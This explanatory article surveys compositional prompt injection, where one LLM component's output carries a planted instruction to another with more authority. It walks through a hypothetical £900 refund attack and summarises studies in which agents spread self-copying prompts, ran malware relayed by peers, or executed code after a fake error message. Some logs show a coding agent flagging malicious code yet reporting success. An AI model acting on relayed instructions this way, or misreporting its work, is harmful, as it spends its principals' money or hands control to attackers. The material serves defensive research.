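# Compositional injection in LLM applications: when one component's output instructs another

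## How LLM applications pass text between components

Compositional injection is an attack on software built around large language models (LLMs). An attacker plants an instruction in something that one component of the application reads, such as an email. That component repeats the instruction in its output, and a second component reads the output and acts on the instruction with permissions the first never had. The attack is possible because an LLM receives all its input as one run of text, and because developers often combine several LLMs and tools that write text for one another.

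### What a single model receives

On its own, an LLM only takes one text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. *Large Language Models as Software Components* (2024) defines an LLM-integrated application as a system in which ordinary software writes the prompt and processes the response. One application can hold several LLM components, each with its own way of building a prompt. In the simplest case, the prompt has two parts, which *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes as an instruction joined end to end with data. For example, the prompt might be a request to classify a social media post as spam or not, followed by the post.

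An agent, meaning a model that can call tools and choose its next step, usually gets a longer mixture:

- the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the model's role and rules
- the user's input
- documents that a retriever (a search component) has fetched because they look relevant
- tool descriptions, which give each tool's name, its purpose and the form of its arguments
- tool results, the text that comes back after a tool has run
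- memory, such as the conversation so far or notes from earlier sessions
- messages from other agents

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and supplies the arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, parses the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context. The model then reads the whole context again, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

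A chat template joins text from the system, the user and tools just before the model processes it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the result as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that an LLM processes), with a marker at the start of each part to show which source supplied it. Only these markers distinguish a developer's rule from a sentence in a stranger's email, because the model's architecture handles both the same way.

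Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with parameterised queries. The developer sends the command and the values separately, and the database engine cannot execute a value, whatever it contains. An LLM has no separate channel for data. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that an LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no underlying distinction between data and instructions.

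Models learn in training to give role markers some weight, but not enough to reliably separate one role's text from another's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports a way to measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage, using identical neutral web text wrapped in each of five role markers. When the marker indicated one role and the writing style another, the model assigned the role that matched the style. If this also holds for text passed between components, an instruction would carry more authority after another model had rewritten it in the application's businesslike prose, though this is an inference and not a measured result.

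Failure rates vary widely between models. Hofer and colleagues searched automatically for injections that would make an agent perform an unauthorised action, using 80 task pairs in simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat settings. Their better search method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 5% against GPT-5, which is still high for a component that moves money. Stating trust levels in the prompt helps only partly. Dong and colleagues labelled one part of a prompt as binding privacy policy and another as an untrusted memo, which pressed for personal details. Under the strictest of four policy wordings, models still copied forbidden details into a tool call in 8 of 30 sessions. All eight came from the three Claude configurations and none from the two DeepSeek ones. The test was small, used invented profiles and sent no data off the machine,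 but it showed that the labels did not stop every model from copying forbidden details.

### How the components join up

In an application with several components, one component's output becomes part of another's context. Sometimes a few lines of code paste a summary into the next prompt. Larger systems use standard protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends MCP when the recipient is a fixed function, such as a database query, and A2A when the recipient has to interpret the request. It also describes systems in which a coordinating agent delegates tasks to specialist agents over A2A, and each specialist uses its own tools over MCP.

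Each connection between components relies on assumptions about what each side has checked. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes two such assumptions in MCP. The application trusts the server (the program that offers the tools) to keep each tool's effects within bounds, and the server trusts that the arguments it receives come from an authorised application with vetted inputs. But a model writes those arguments based on whatever it has read, so they can contain a stranger's words that nobody has vetted. Syed holds that both assumptions often fail in practice.

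A message from another agent has no defined level of trust. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, class system and user prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents as somewhere in between, since most research treats them as safe. Their scheme has no separate category for another model's output. Its trust level depends on where the developer puts it. If the developer pastes it into the slot meant for the user's request, it gets the same trust as that request.

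Designers also choose how much of the message history to pass on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compares global messaging, in which agents share complete message histories, with local messaging, in which each agent sees only part of what its predecessors wrote. Local messaging makes attacks harder because the injected instruction has to survive every rewrite. However, the later agent loses the original text and with it most of the clues to where a sentence came from.

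### Direct, indirect and compositional injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and refers to attacks in which a model follows untrusted text as though someone with authority over the model had written it.

In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the target model's own input. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chat assistant to ignore its rules on discounts.

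In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in outside content that a model later reads. In David C's example, a job candidate hides text in a CV. When a recruiter asks a model to score the CV, the model follows the hidden text and approves the candidate. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) distinguish indirect injection, where the user is the victim, from direct injection, where the user is the attacker.

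In a compositional injection, an instruction reaches its target through the output of another component of the same application. Suppose a model reads a CV containing a hidden instruction and can only write a short profile of the candidate, which a scheduling agent uses to book interviews. The hidden instruction gets into the profile, and the agent books an interview without opening the CV. This counts as compositional injection whether the attacker planted the text or typed it in, because the definition depends on how the text reached the component that acted. Researchers dispute whether this is a new kind of attack or indirect injection through more components. The broader term compositional attack covers any case where individually harmless steps cause harm together, with or without an injected instruction.

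### The confused deputy

The problem with permissions is much older than LLMs. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to that directory. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

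The faulty line of code in this story is hard to find. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler held one authority from the operators and another from whoever ran it, and had no way to state which it meant to use for which file. A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority and has induced it to do so. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user who has to hand over a capability instead of a name can only specify a file that he may write to himself.

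LLM agents fit the description well. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) traces the problem to the way an agent picks its next action from its entire context, including both user prompts and tool results. If the model treats an attacker's data as a prompt, that data acquires the agent's privilege. LLM agents are harder to protect than Hardy's compiler, which received the user's input in a known place, the file-name argument, where an engineer could attach the right authority to it. An LLM has no such fixed place because any sentence in its context may act as the argument. David C therefore calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that designers can reduce the risk but cannot remove it, whereas they can remove it for the classical kind.

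### A refund in three hops

A shop might handle complaints with three models. A mail reader summarises each incoming email and has no permissions. A triage model turns the summary into a ticket. A refund agent acts on the ticket and is authorised to make payments.

A customer emails to complain that a £40 kettle arrived late. The email also contains an instruction in white text on a white background, which a person can't see. It says that any summary of the email should list a £900 refund to a particular bank account as the required action.

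| Component | What it receives | What it emits | What authority it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | The email, hidden line included | A summary | None; it can only write text |
| Triage model | The summary | A ticket with a category and a requested action | May open tickets |
| Refund agent | The ticket, the refund rules and its tool descriptions | A call to the payment tool, with amount and account | May pay refunds |
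| Payment tool | The call | A payment and a confirmation | Moves the shop's money |

The mail reader extracts what the customer wants, and the hidden line looks like a customer request. So the summary lists a late kettle and a refund of £900 to the stated account. A hop is one transfer of text from one component to the next, and the first hop brings the summary, but not the email, to the triage model. The triage model receives only text from inside the application, with no sign that the refund request was in white type, and it writes a ticket with the category "refund" and the amount and account filled in.

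On the second hop, the refund agent receives the ticket in the same format as tickets that the shop's staff write, and it writes a call to the payment tool. On the third hop, the tool checks that the call is well formed and comes from the refund agent. Both checks pass, so the tool sends the money.

No component has exceeded its permissions. A reviewer who looked only at the mail reader would probably pass it, because the worst it can do is write a bad summary, and a reviewer of the payment tool would find that its access check works. Like the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy", the refund agent misuses authority it legitimately holds, because it pays out the shop's money based on a sentence that a customer wrote.

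The attacker also doesn't need much ingenuity to pass an instruction from one component to the next. In one version of Lee and Tiwari's attack, the planted text told the first agent to state an instruction, which the second agent then received as part of its input. In another, the text also made each agent copy it to the next. An attack on the refund chain doesn't need this copying step, because the first two models are meant to pass requests along.

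David C repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the refund agent handling the kettle complaint could request a refund, as the customer can, but could not grant one. The rule is easy to apply to the mail reader, which receives the email directly, but much harder to apply two hops later, when nothing in the ticket shows that a customer supplied the account number. The application would have to pass along a taint with the text, a label marking it as derived from an untrusted source.

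*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes pairing a privileged model, which plans and calls tools, with a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text. The quarantined model's output must either meet safety constraints or go into a variable that the privileged model can pass on without seeing the contents. The shop's designers took half of this precaution. They quarantined the mail reader but let it return free text.

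### Other names for the same thing

The vocabulary is unsettled, and anyone who searches for one term will miss work published under the others. Four names recur:

- Second-order prompt injection stresses recruitment: text stored in a record leads a weak agent to enlist a stronger one. AppOmni, a security company, used the name for its findings on ServiceNow's agents, which The Hacker News (2025) covered that November.
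- LLM-to-LLM prompt injection, Lee and Tiwari's general term, stresses the sender, which is another model and not an outside document.
- Prompt infection, their name for the self-copying form, stresses spread: each compromised agent repeats the malicious text to the next, much as a computer virus does.
- Protocol pivoting, Syed's term, stresses the crossing from one protocol to another, for example from an MCP tool to an agent reached over A2A, which inherits the first agent's trust.

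*CommandSans* (2025) uses "second-order injection" in another sense, to mean an injection that first targets the model guarding the agent. It induces the guard to overlook instructions it should remove, so that the real injection reaches the agent. This also fits the definition of compositional injection, since the agent receives the instruction in the guard's output, but the emphasis is on getting past the guard.

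Protocol pivoting has the least supporting research so far. Syed describes the pattern in an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that expires in December 2026 unless renewed, and presents it as a subject for further analysis, without an experiment. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) cites the draft and measures a flow from a local MCP result into a remote A2A message, but it tracks data leaving the system. Brodt and colleagues classify movement between agents as lateral movement, the established security term for an intruder's progress from one machine to the next. The term "compositional" appears in *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of attacks on agent systems, which lists it and "indirect" as a single entry, separated by a slash.

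## How injection between components differs from direct injection

The table compares compositional injection with the direct and indirect kinds.

| | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Compositional injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the attacker is | A user of the application | An outsider who can write something the model will read | Either; the attacker must reach some component, but not the one that acts |
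| First component deceived | The model that acts | The model that acts | An earlier component, which may only repeat the text |
| Whose authority the attacker uses | That of the model the attacker is writing to | That of the model reading the content, often on behalf of a user who is the victim | That of a later component, which the first one may lack |
| What the final component sees as the source | The user | A document, web page or tool result | Another part of the same application |
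| Where a filter would have to stand | On the user's input | On outside content, before the model reads it | On every hop, or at the final action with a record of where the text came from |

The apparent source matters because developers can warn a model that users may lie and web pages may contain instructions, but it is less natural to warn a refund agent about tickets from the shop's own triage model, since acting on those tickets is the agent's job. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, describes the result in attacks passed between agents, where the recipient carries out a command from an internal agent that the system might have rejected if the attacker had sent it directly.

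Filters are also harder to place. In the refund example, a filter on the ticket would find a category, an amount and an account number, which legitimate refund tickets also contain. An attack may not even need an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an account number that an attacker controls. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent follows the request step by step and pays the attacker. The account number doesn't look hostile, so a filter would need to track where it came from.

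Adding more filters doesn't necessarily help. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that current defences rarely compose. An injection detector, a retrieval filter and a safety classifier may each work well alone and still fail against an attacker who works through them over a long interaction. The survey lists as an open question whether a safety policy still holds after a model has summarised, translated or compressed the text the policy applies to.

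### Why safe parts do not add up to a safe whole

Mathematically, each model in the refund chain is a function: f for the mail reader, g for the triage model and h for the refund agent. For an email e, the whole application is their composition:

F(e) = h(g(f(e)))

Suppose the shop tests each component separately. The mail reader passes if its summary reports what the email asks for, the triage model passes if the ticket matches the summary, and the refund agent passes if the call matches the ticket. All three pass on the kettle email, because the email does ask for £900 and each component reproduces that request accurately. But the shop wants to pay only the refunds it owes, and none of the three tests checks the final payment against the original email and the order records.

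To prove something about the whole, the shop would have to connect the tests. Each component has an assumption A about its input and a guarantee G about its output. The application has the required property S if the first component's assumption holds for every email, each component keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, and all of these implications are true:

- G(f) implies A(g)
- G(g) implies A(h)
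- G(h) implies S

The refund agent assumes that somebody entitled to approve a refund wrote the ticket. The triage model guarantees only that the ticket matches the summary, which does not establish that the writer had that authority. Testing either component against its own specification would not reveal this fault, because it lies in the mismatch between the two specifications.

This method, known as assume-guarantee reasoning, shows that components can be combined safely when each one's guarantees satisfy the others' assumptions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes it for single agents, with separate layers for policy compliance, the state of the environment and physical feasibility. Each layer would guarantee, with some probability, what the next layer assumes. The paper leaves multi-agent systems as an open problem.

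The difficulty also arises in software without LLMs. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) links it to research on feature interaction, where software features that work correctly alone behave incompatibly together. Engineers responded partly by testing combinations of settings as well as individual settings.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, where a capability is something an agent can do or obtain. This can happen when the forbidden capability requires two others at once and each agent holds only one of them. The counterexample is deliberately minimal, with only three capabilities. Similarly, in the refund chain, one component accepts requests from strangers and another can pay out money, so the combination lets a stranger direct a payment.

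The paper concludes that checking components one by one gives no formal guarantee about the system, and that better component design cannot fix this. The first conclusion follows from the proof, but the second is too strong if component design includes deciding what a component may output. If the mail reader could return only an order number and one of five complaint categories, it could not pass on a bank account or an amount, and a stranger would have much less influence over the payment.

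Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that when an agent combines a language model with a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can predict in every case whether it will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. Limits on context and running time make the question decidable but PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. They also state that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. These results rule out a checker that works for every possible agent, but a shop may still be able to prove something about its own three models and one payment tool, particularly if it restricts what each model can output.

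### The rule of the least trusted input

The refund agent made a false assumption about who had written the ticket. Information-flow control, an older technique, tracks this kind of information by labelling every value, and it restricts where values with a given label may go. Girrens and Wang distinguish two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels, which follow the Bell–LaPadula model, keep secrets from unauthorised readers. Integrity labels, which follow the Biba model, keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy inputs. Injection is mainly an integrity problem, although attackers often use it to steal secrets.

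The integrity rule is that an output is no more trustworthy than its least trusted input. With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, a component with inputs x₁ to xₙ gives

trust(output) = min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ))

The mail reader's prompt combines the developer's instruction, labelled 1, with the email, labelled 0, so the summary is labelled 0, as are the ticket and the payment call that follow from it. If the payment tool accepts only calls labelled 1, it rejects the £900 refund without any model having to recognise the hidden line as an attack. But it also rejects every legitimate refund that began with an email.

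The rule is less restrictive in ordinary code, where an engineer can see which inputs affect which outputs. A program might calculate a refund from the order price and copy the customer's comment into a separate field. The comment's low label then doesn't affect the refund amount. In an LLM call, any word in the prompt may influence any word in the response, so without further evidence, a safe tracking system has to give the whole response the lowest label in the prompt.

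The problem gets worse as an agent keeps working. FIDES, an agent system that Girrens and Wang discuss, combines the labels of everything in the planning model's context into one label and checks each tool call against it. A single untrusted email can therefore restrict later, unrelated actions.

Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, avoids some of this by having a model write a complete plan before any tool runs. Untrusted text never reaches the planning model, and the system can label individual results. SPA still completed far fewer tasks with its information-flow checks on. The share fell from 53.0% to 29.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on an extended version in which later requests reuse earlier results. Most of the lost tasks failed because a legitimate plan passed a tool's output to an action requiring higher integrity. With the checks on, one standard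 attack succeeded in 0.0% of cases on AgentDojo and 0.2% on the extended version.

Designers can recover some of this work through endorsement, a check that justifies raising a label. For example, the shop could look up the order, cap the refund at the price paid, and return the money to the original card. The email would then influence only which order the shop refunds. Ordinary code or an employee can do this check. Under the rule, another LLM cannot do it alone, because its verdict on an untrusted summary is also untrusted.

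### The theorem in the coding-harness paper

In a November 2026 preprint, *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues apply information-flow labels to a coding harness, the software that connects a model to a command line, files and a network so that it can write and run code. They also use a theorem from a companion paper, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), to explain why aligning agents one at a time cannot secure a group. According to the theorem, a group's state consists of "the individual states together with the relations coupling them".

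In the companion paper, however, this statement introduces a definition. It describes the collective state as a list of each agent's possible states, plus the partial translations that let one agent interpret another's language. Because it is a definition, it has no proof, and it doesn't mention security.

The nearest proved result is about memory. Agents of limited size must eventually repeat a joint state if they have nowhere else to store information. If they can read and write an external memory that persists and has no preset size limit, that argument no longer applies, and the group's history can exceed what the agents could hold between them. The proof also assumes some ability to translate between agents. It involves no attacker, permissions or secrets, so it can't show that separately checked agents are unsafe together.

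Agents can leak a secret together even when each one acts within its permissions. In an example from Hegelich and colleagues, agent A reads a secret and writes an encoded version to a shared file. Agent B then reads the file and posts its contents to an approved website.

A proposition in the preprint's appendix addresses this case. The harness keeps a ledger in which a file takes on the labels of the agent that wrote it, and any agent that reads the file takes on the file's labels. The proposition states that once A has handled sensitive data and B has read A's file, the harness blocks B from contacting the network or running arbitrary programs, unless an authorised step has removed the sensitive content or cleared the label. The proof sketch follows the labels from A to the file to B. It assumes that every channel between the agents passes through the harness and that the first label is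 right.

The proposition also concerns outgoing secrets, while the refund attack brings in an instruction. For incoming text, the harness has a separate four-level scale: trusted, sanitised, derived and untrusted. Combining two values gives the less trusted level, following the rule of the least trusted input. But when the harness produces a structured summary of an untrusted bug report, it relabels the text from untrusted to derived, and the agent may then edit files and run isolated tests.

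This loosens the rule at the point where a compositional injection would get through. A summary of the kettle email would move to a more trusted level with the £900 request still in it. The harness limits the harm by denying derived text access to the network and arbitrary commands. Summarising doesn't show that the text is clean, so the relabelling depends on a judgement about which actions are safe enough to allow.

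A small test indicates what the designers gain by it. Hegelich and colleagues ran 12 attacks and 12 legitimate coding workflows, each with five steps, under three policies:

| Policy | Attacks stopped | Legitimate workflows blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each step separately | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Block most actions after any untrusted or sensitive input | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Graded labels with a shared ledger | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

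Of the four attacks that the first policy missed, only two clearly depended on earlier steps. One was the leak through a shared file, and in the other an untrusted bug report led to the use of a permitted command-line program. The remaining two hid dangerous content inside a permitted file operation, and closer inspection of that step alone could have caught them. The second policy blocked every legitimate workflow that began with outside text, such as a bug report or a crash log. The perfect score for graded labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same team designed the defence and the test cases. With only 12 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the share stopped is also wide, from 74% to 100%.

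### The arithmetic of hops

Information-flow labels record whether an instruction could have influenced an output, but the attacker's chance of success also depends on how often each component passes the instruction on.

Take a relay of four components in which only the first reads the attacker's text. Each of the three hops preserves the instruction with a chance of 0.8, and the last component acts on it with a chance of 0.5. The attack succeeds with a chance of

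0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.256

An attack is less likely to succeed over a longer relay. With six hops instead of three, the chance falls from 0.256 to about 0.13. But an attacker can usually try again, and ten independent attempts at 0.256 each give a chance of 1 − 0.744¹⁰, or about 0.95, that at least one succeeds. The shop's mail reader might also preserve the instruction with a probability above 0.8, since it is designed to extract customers' requests.

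The calculation changes if all four components read the original text, as they might when agents share a complete message history. If each acts on it with a chance of 0.2, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

In this arrangement, extra components increase the risk, and how much that matters depends on their permissions. If only the refund agent can make payments, the chance of a false refund from its reading the email directly is still 0.2, no matter how many other models have read the email.

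Both calculations assume that the components fail independently. The relay calculation doesn't need this assumption if each number is the chance that a hop succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* uses this method, the chain rule of probability, to derive its system-wide safety bounds. Testing each component alone doesn't measure those conditional chances, and multiplying the separate results can be badly wrong when the components share a model, because a wording that works on one copy will often work on the others.

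Suppose that 60% of attack wordings survive every hop through a model, while the other 40% survive each hop only half the time. A test of any single hop would still give an average survival rate of 0.8. But the chance of surviving three hops is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.65, compared with 0.8³ = 0.51 if the hops were independent. The whole relay's chance of success is then about 0.33 instead of 0.26.

Sharing a model has the opposite effect when all the components read the original text. Suppose a quarter of wordings make the model act on the injection with a chance of 0.8, and the rest never work. The average chance for one component is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one of four acts is only about 0.25, because most wordings fail on all of them.

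An attacker with access to the same model can test wordings in advance and choose one that works well. This raises the chance of success in the relay to 0.5 and the chance that at least one of the four direct readers acts to above 0.99. Defenders therefore learn little from an average success rate over random wordings. The assume-guarantee proposal also leaves open how to estimate safety bounds from runs that are not independent.

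### Whether it is a new class of attack

Compositional injection overlaps with indirect injection. An email normally reaches a model through a mail tool, which is itself a component, so on a literal reading many ordinary indirect injections are also compositional. The refund chain differs because its mail reader rewrites the email and drops the evidence of who wrote it, whereas a mail tool returns text that is still identifiable as an email.

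The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) uses the term "protocol pivoting" for attacks that cross from one protocol to another and so reach capabilities available only through the second. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who demonstrated attacks between agents at several large organisations, argues that this is a new class of attack. The argument is that the designers of each protocol planned its security as though it would operate alone. The French site Developpez, in *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, compares this to guarding each front door but not the corridor between them.

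Protocol pivoting differs somewhat from compositional injection. One of the preprint's three scenarios involves a malicious agent impersonating another, an identity problem that may not require an injected instruction. The refund chain, by contrast, could run within one protocol or without any. If Mohiuddin is right, it falls largely to the people who write and connect protocols to specify what authority, if any, a message keeps when it crosses from one protocol to another, and to test the crossing as well as each protocol.

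Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec disagrees and considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the iXBT article. His view fits common definitions. Girrens and Wang's definition of indirect injection, for example, includes tool outputs and doesn't depend on how many components handled the content first. The refund agent also treats data as instructions, as any other injected model does.

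In Vervier's view, a security team can keep its existing methods and extend them to internal messages. The danger is that the team filters outside input, records prompt injection as dealt with, and never checks internal messages. Existing tests can encourage this mistake. AgentDojo resets the agent's state between tasks, so it cannot measure attacks that wait in storage until a later request. Girrens and Wang had to build the extended version to measure them. A middle position, from an analysis quoted in the Developpez article, is that the underlying flaws are familiar and their fixes have not changed in 20 years, but a separate name prompts defenders and standards bodies to design for the problem.

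Brodt and colleagues object to the term "prompt injection" because they think it suggests a single, simple vulnerability. In their account, injection only gives the attacker initial access, and the harm comes from the stages that follow. They call the whole operation "promptware" and compare it to a malware campaign. They cite two demonstrations as evidence, one using a calendar invitation and the other a self-copying email, though neither included every stage of their model.

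Since they don't expect current LLM technology to prevent injection, they recommend assuming that an attacker will get in and limiting the damage. For the shop, that would mean capping the refunds its agent can issue and having staff approve larger ones. A cap limits the loss from any one false ticket, whichever component the instruction came through, but an attacker could still collect many small refunds below the cap.

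## Experiments in which one model's output instructs another

The hop arithmetic above used invented probabilities. Lee and Tiwari measured some real success rates in their 2024 study of prompt infection. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old, but their experiment shows which comparisons such a study needs.

### Prompt Infection

In each test application, the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page that contained the attacker's text. Later agents, such as a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer, worked on its output. Lee and Tiwari combined each of 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and links to malware), making 360 pairs. They counted an attack as successful if the last agent produced the malicious output and kept the planted text hidden. Data theft, which they tested separately, required three compromised agents: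 a reader, one that fetched personal records from a file, and one that wrote code to send the records out.

Planted text usually worked better when it made each agent copy it to the next than when it only told the first agent to state an instruction. When the agents shared their full message history, copying raised the success rate by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the history, the copying version succeeded about 20% less often. The version without copying rarely got past the second agent.

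Data theft was an exception, as the version without copying did better by 8.48% on average when more than three agents shared a history. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying the text added work to an already complicated task.

GPT-4o was more likely than GPT-3.5 to ignore the planted text, but it carried out the attack more accurately once compromised. In a chart of why self-copying attacks failed, ignoring the text accounts for 66% for GPT-4o and 9% for GPT-3.5, figures best read as shares of the failed attacks. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the text while copying it, or did nothing, so attacks succeeded more often overall against GPT-4o.

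These results do not isolate the effect of the extra hop, because Lee and Tiwari did not also give the same instruction directly to the last agent. Their baseline shows only what copying adds once an instruction is already in the chain.

Lee and Tiwari also tried a defence that puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent can tell it from a user's request. This tagging alone cut the attacks' success rate by only 5%. An existing defence that marks other agents' text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through after Lee and Tiwari adapted the planted text to it. Tagging and marking together stopped every attack. Tagging combined with an order never to modify the user's instructions let 3% through. All the attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones may get past such defences.

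A separate experiment simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. One resident started with the self-copying instruction in place of its normal system prompt. The instruction reached all 10 residents of the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 of the largest by about turn 11. It spread quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected when more of the meetings are between agents already infected.

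The spread depended on which memories the agents recalled. Each agent could recall three at a time, chosen partly by an importance score from 1 to 10 that a model assigned. GPT-4o gave the planted instruction an average score of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. When the planted text also asked the model that scored memories for the highest score, GPT-4o gave it 10, so residents recalled it and the infection took over the town.

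### Running code through an orchestrator

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether a relayed instruction could make an application run an attacker's program. They used the open-source frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In most set-ups, a model called an orchestrator assigned each step to a specialist agent and read the agent's report before choosing the next step.

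The attack starts when a user asks to see a file or web page that contains the attacker's text. The text imitates an error message, according to which the file opens only if someone runs it as a program. The file-reading agent can't run programs, so it reports the error. The orchestrator treats the report as a technical obstacle and asks the code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer. Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a trusted agent's status report.

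The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, with ten runs for each combination of model, set-up, user request and error message. Averaged across models, attacks through a web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on which of five set-ups was used. This range is approximate, because simple means of the per-model rates are higher in most set-ups. For one AutoGen set-up, the paper reports 58%, but the four models' rates average about 77%.

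Systems built on GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of runs with the malicious web page. Three injection templates from earlier research succeeded in only 0% or 1% of runs wherever the team tried them, and GPT-4o never complied when a user openly asked for a program that would hand over control of the computer.

But the instructions differed. The open request named a harmful act, the older templates used their own wording, and the new attack disguised the act as a way to open a file. The disguise may explain much of the difference in results. In MetaGPT, however, the open request succeeded in 50% of runs and the disguised attack in 45%. A cleaner test would show the same false error message to a single agent that can both read files and run them.

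The logs give better evidence that the relay itself caused trouble, because they show attacks continuing after an agent had recognised the danger. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the malicious program and wrote warnings next to it, but told the orchestrator that the task had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the coding agent to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment telling people not to run it. A third agent then ran it.

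### Requests from a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, came closer to a direct comparison. They tried to make 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, install malware on a test machine. The same command arrived by three routes:

- a user typed it to an agent with access to a command line
- an agent with the same access found it hidden in a document
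- an agent without that access found it in a document and passed it to a peer that had the access

The paper counts a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware at least once in up to 18 runs. Its headline result is that 17 of the 18 models were vulnerable to the typed command, 15 to the document and all 18 to the peer. A model that ran the malware one time in ten would have about an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 independent runs.

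The detailed results show a smaller difference. Each of the 18 models faced six versions of the attack, making 108 combinations for each route. The malware ran in 80 of them when a user typed the command, 63 when the agent found it in a document, and 88 when a peer sent it. Six models ran more versions from a peer than from a user, seven ran the same number, and five ran fewer.

The peer route made the most difference for the cautious models. Llama 4 ran none of the six versions when they came from a user or a document, but ran four when they came from a peer. Claude 4 Opus ran two from a user, one from a document and five from a peer.

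Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. This is plausible, but the text differed as well as the sender. The user and document versions surrounded the command with urgent demands to run it without asking, which may have made cautious models suspicious. The peer received only the bare command, and its system prompt said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. Without a test in which a user types the bare command, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the sender.

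| Study | What it compared with the relayed attack | What changed besides the route |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Tiwari | An instruction passed on without self-copying | The route was the same; the text changed |
| Triedman and colleagues | An open request from the user, and older injection templates | The wording and the disguise |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | The same command from a user or a document | The text around the command, and the agent's system prompt |

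An extra hop can also block an attack. In a smaller test, Lupinacci and colleagues used agents built on three of the models, with a tool that checks a network connection as their only tool. A user or a document could still trick the models into adding the malicious command to the tool's input. In the two-agent version, the attack failed on all three models because the second agent's tool needed only the network address, so the agent took that from the message and dropped the rest. The attack worked again when the tool was a program whose own options could run other commands.

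### Newer models and larger systems

There are still few good measurements of these attacks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reviews earlier work, including Lee and Tiwari's, and finds that none of it systematically lists the attack routes in multi-agent systems and measures their success rates.

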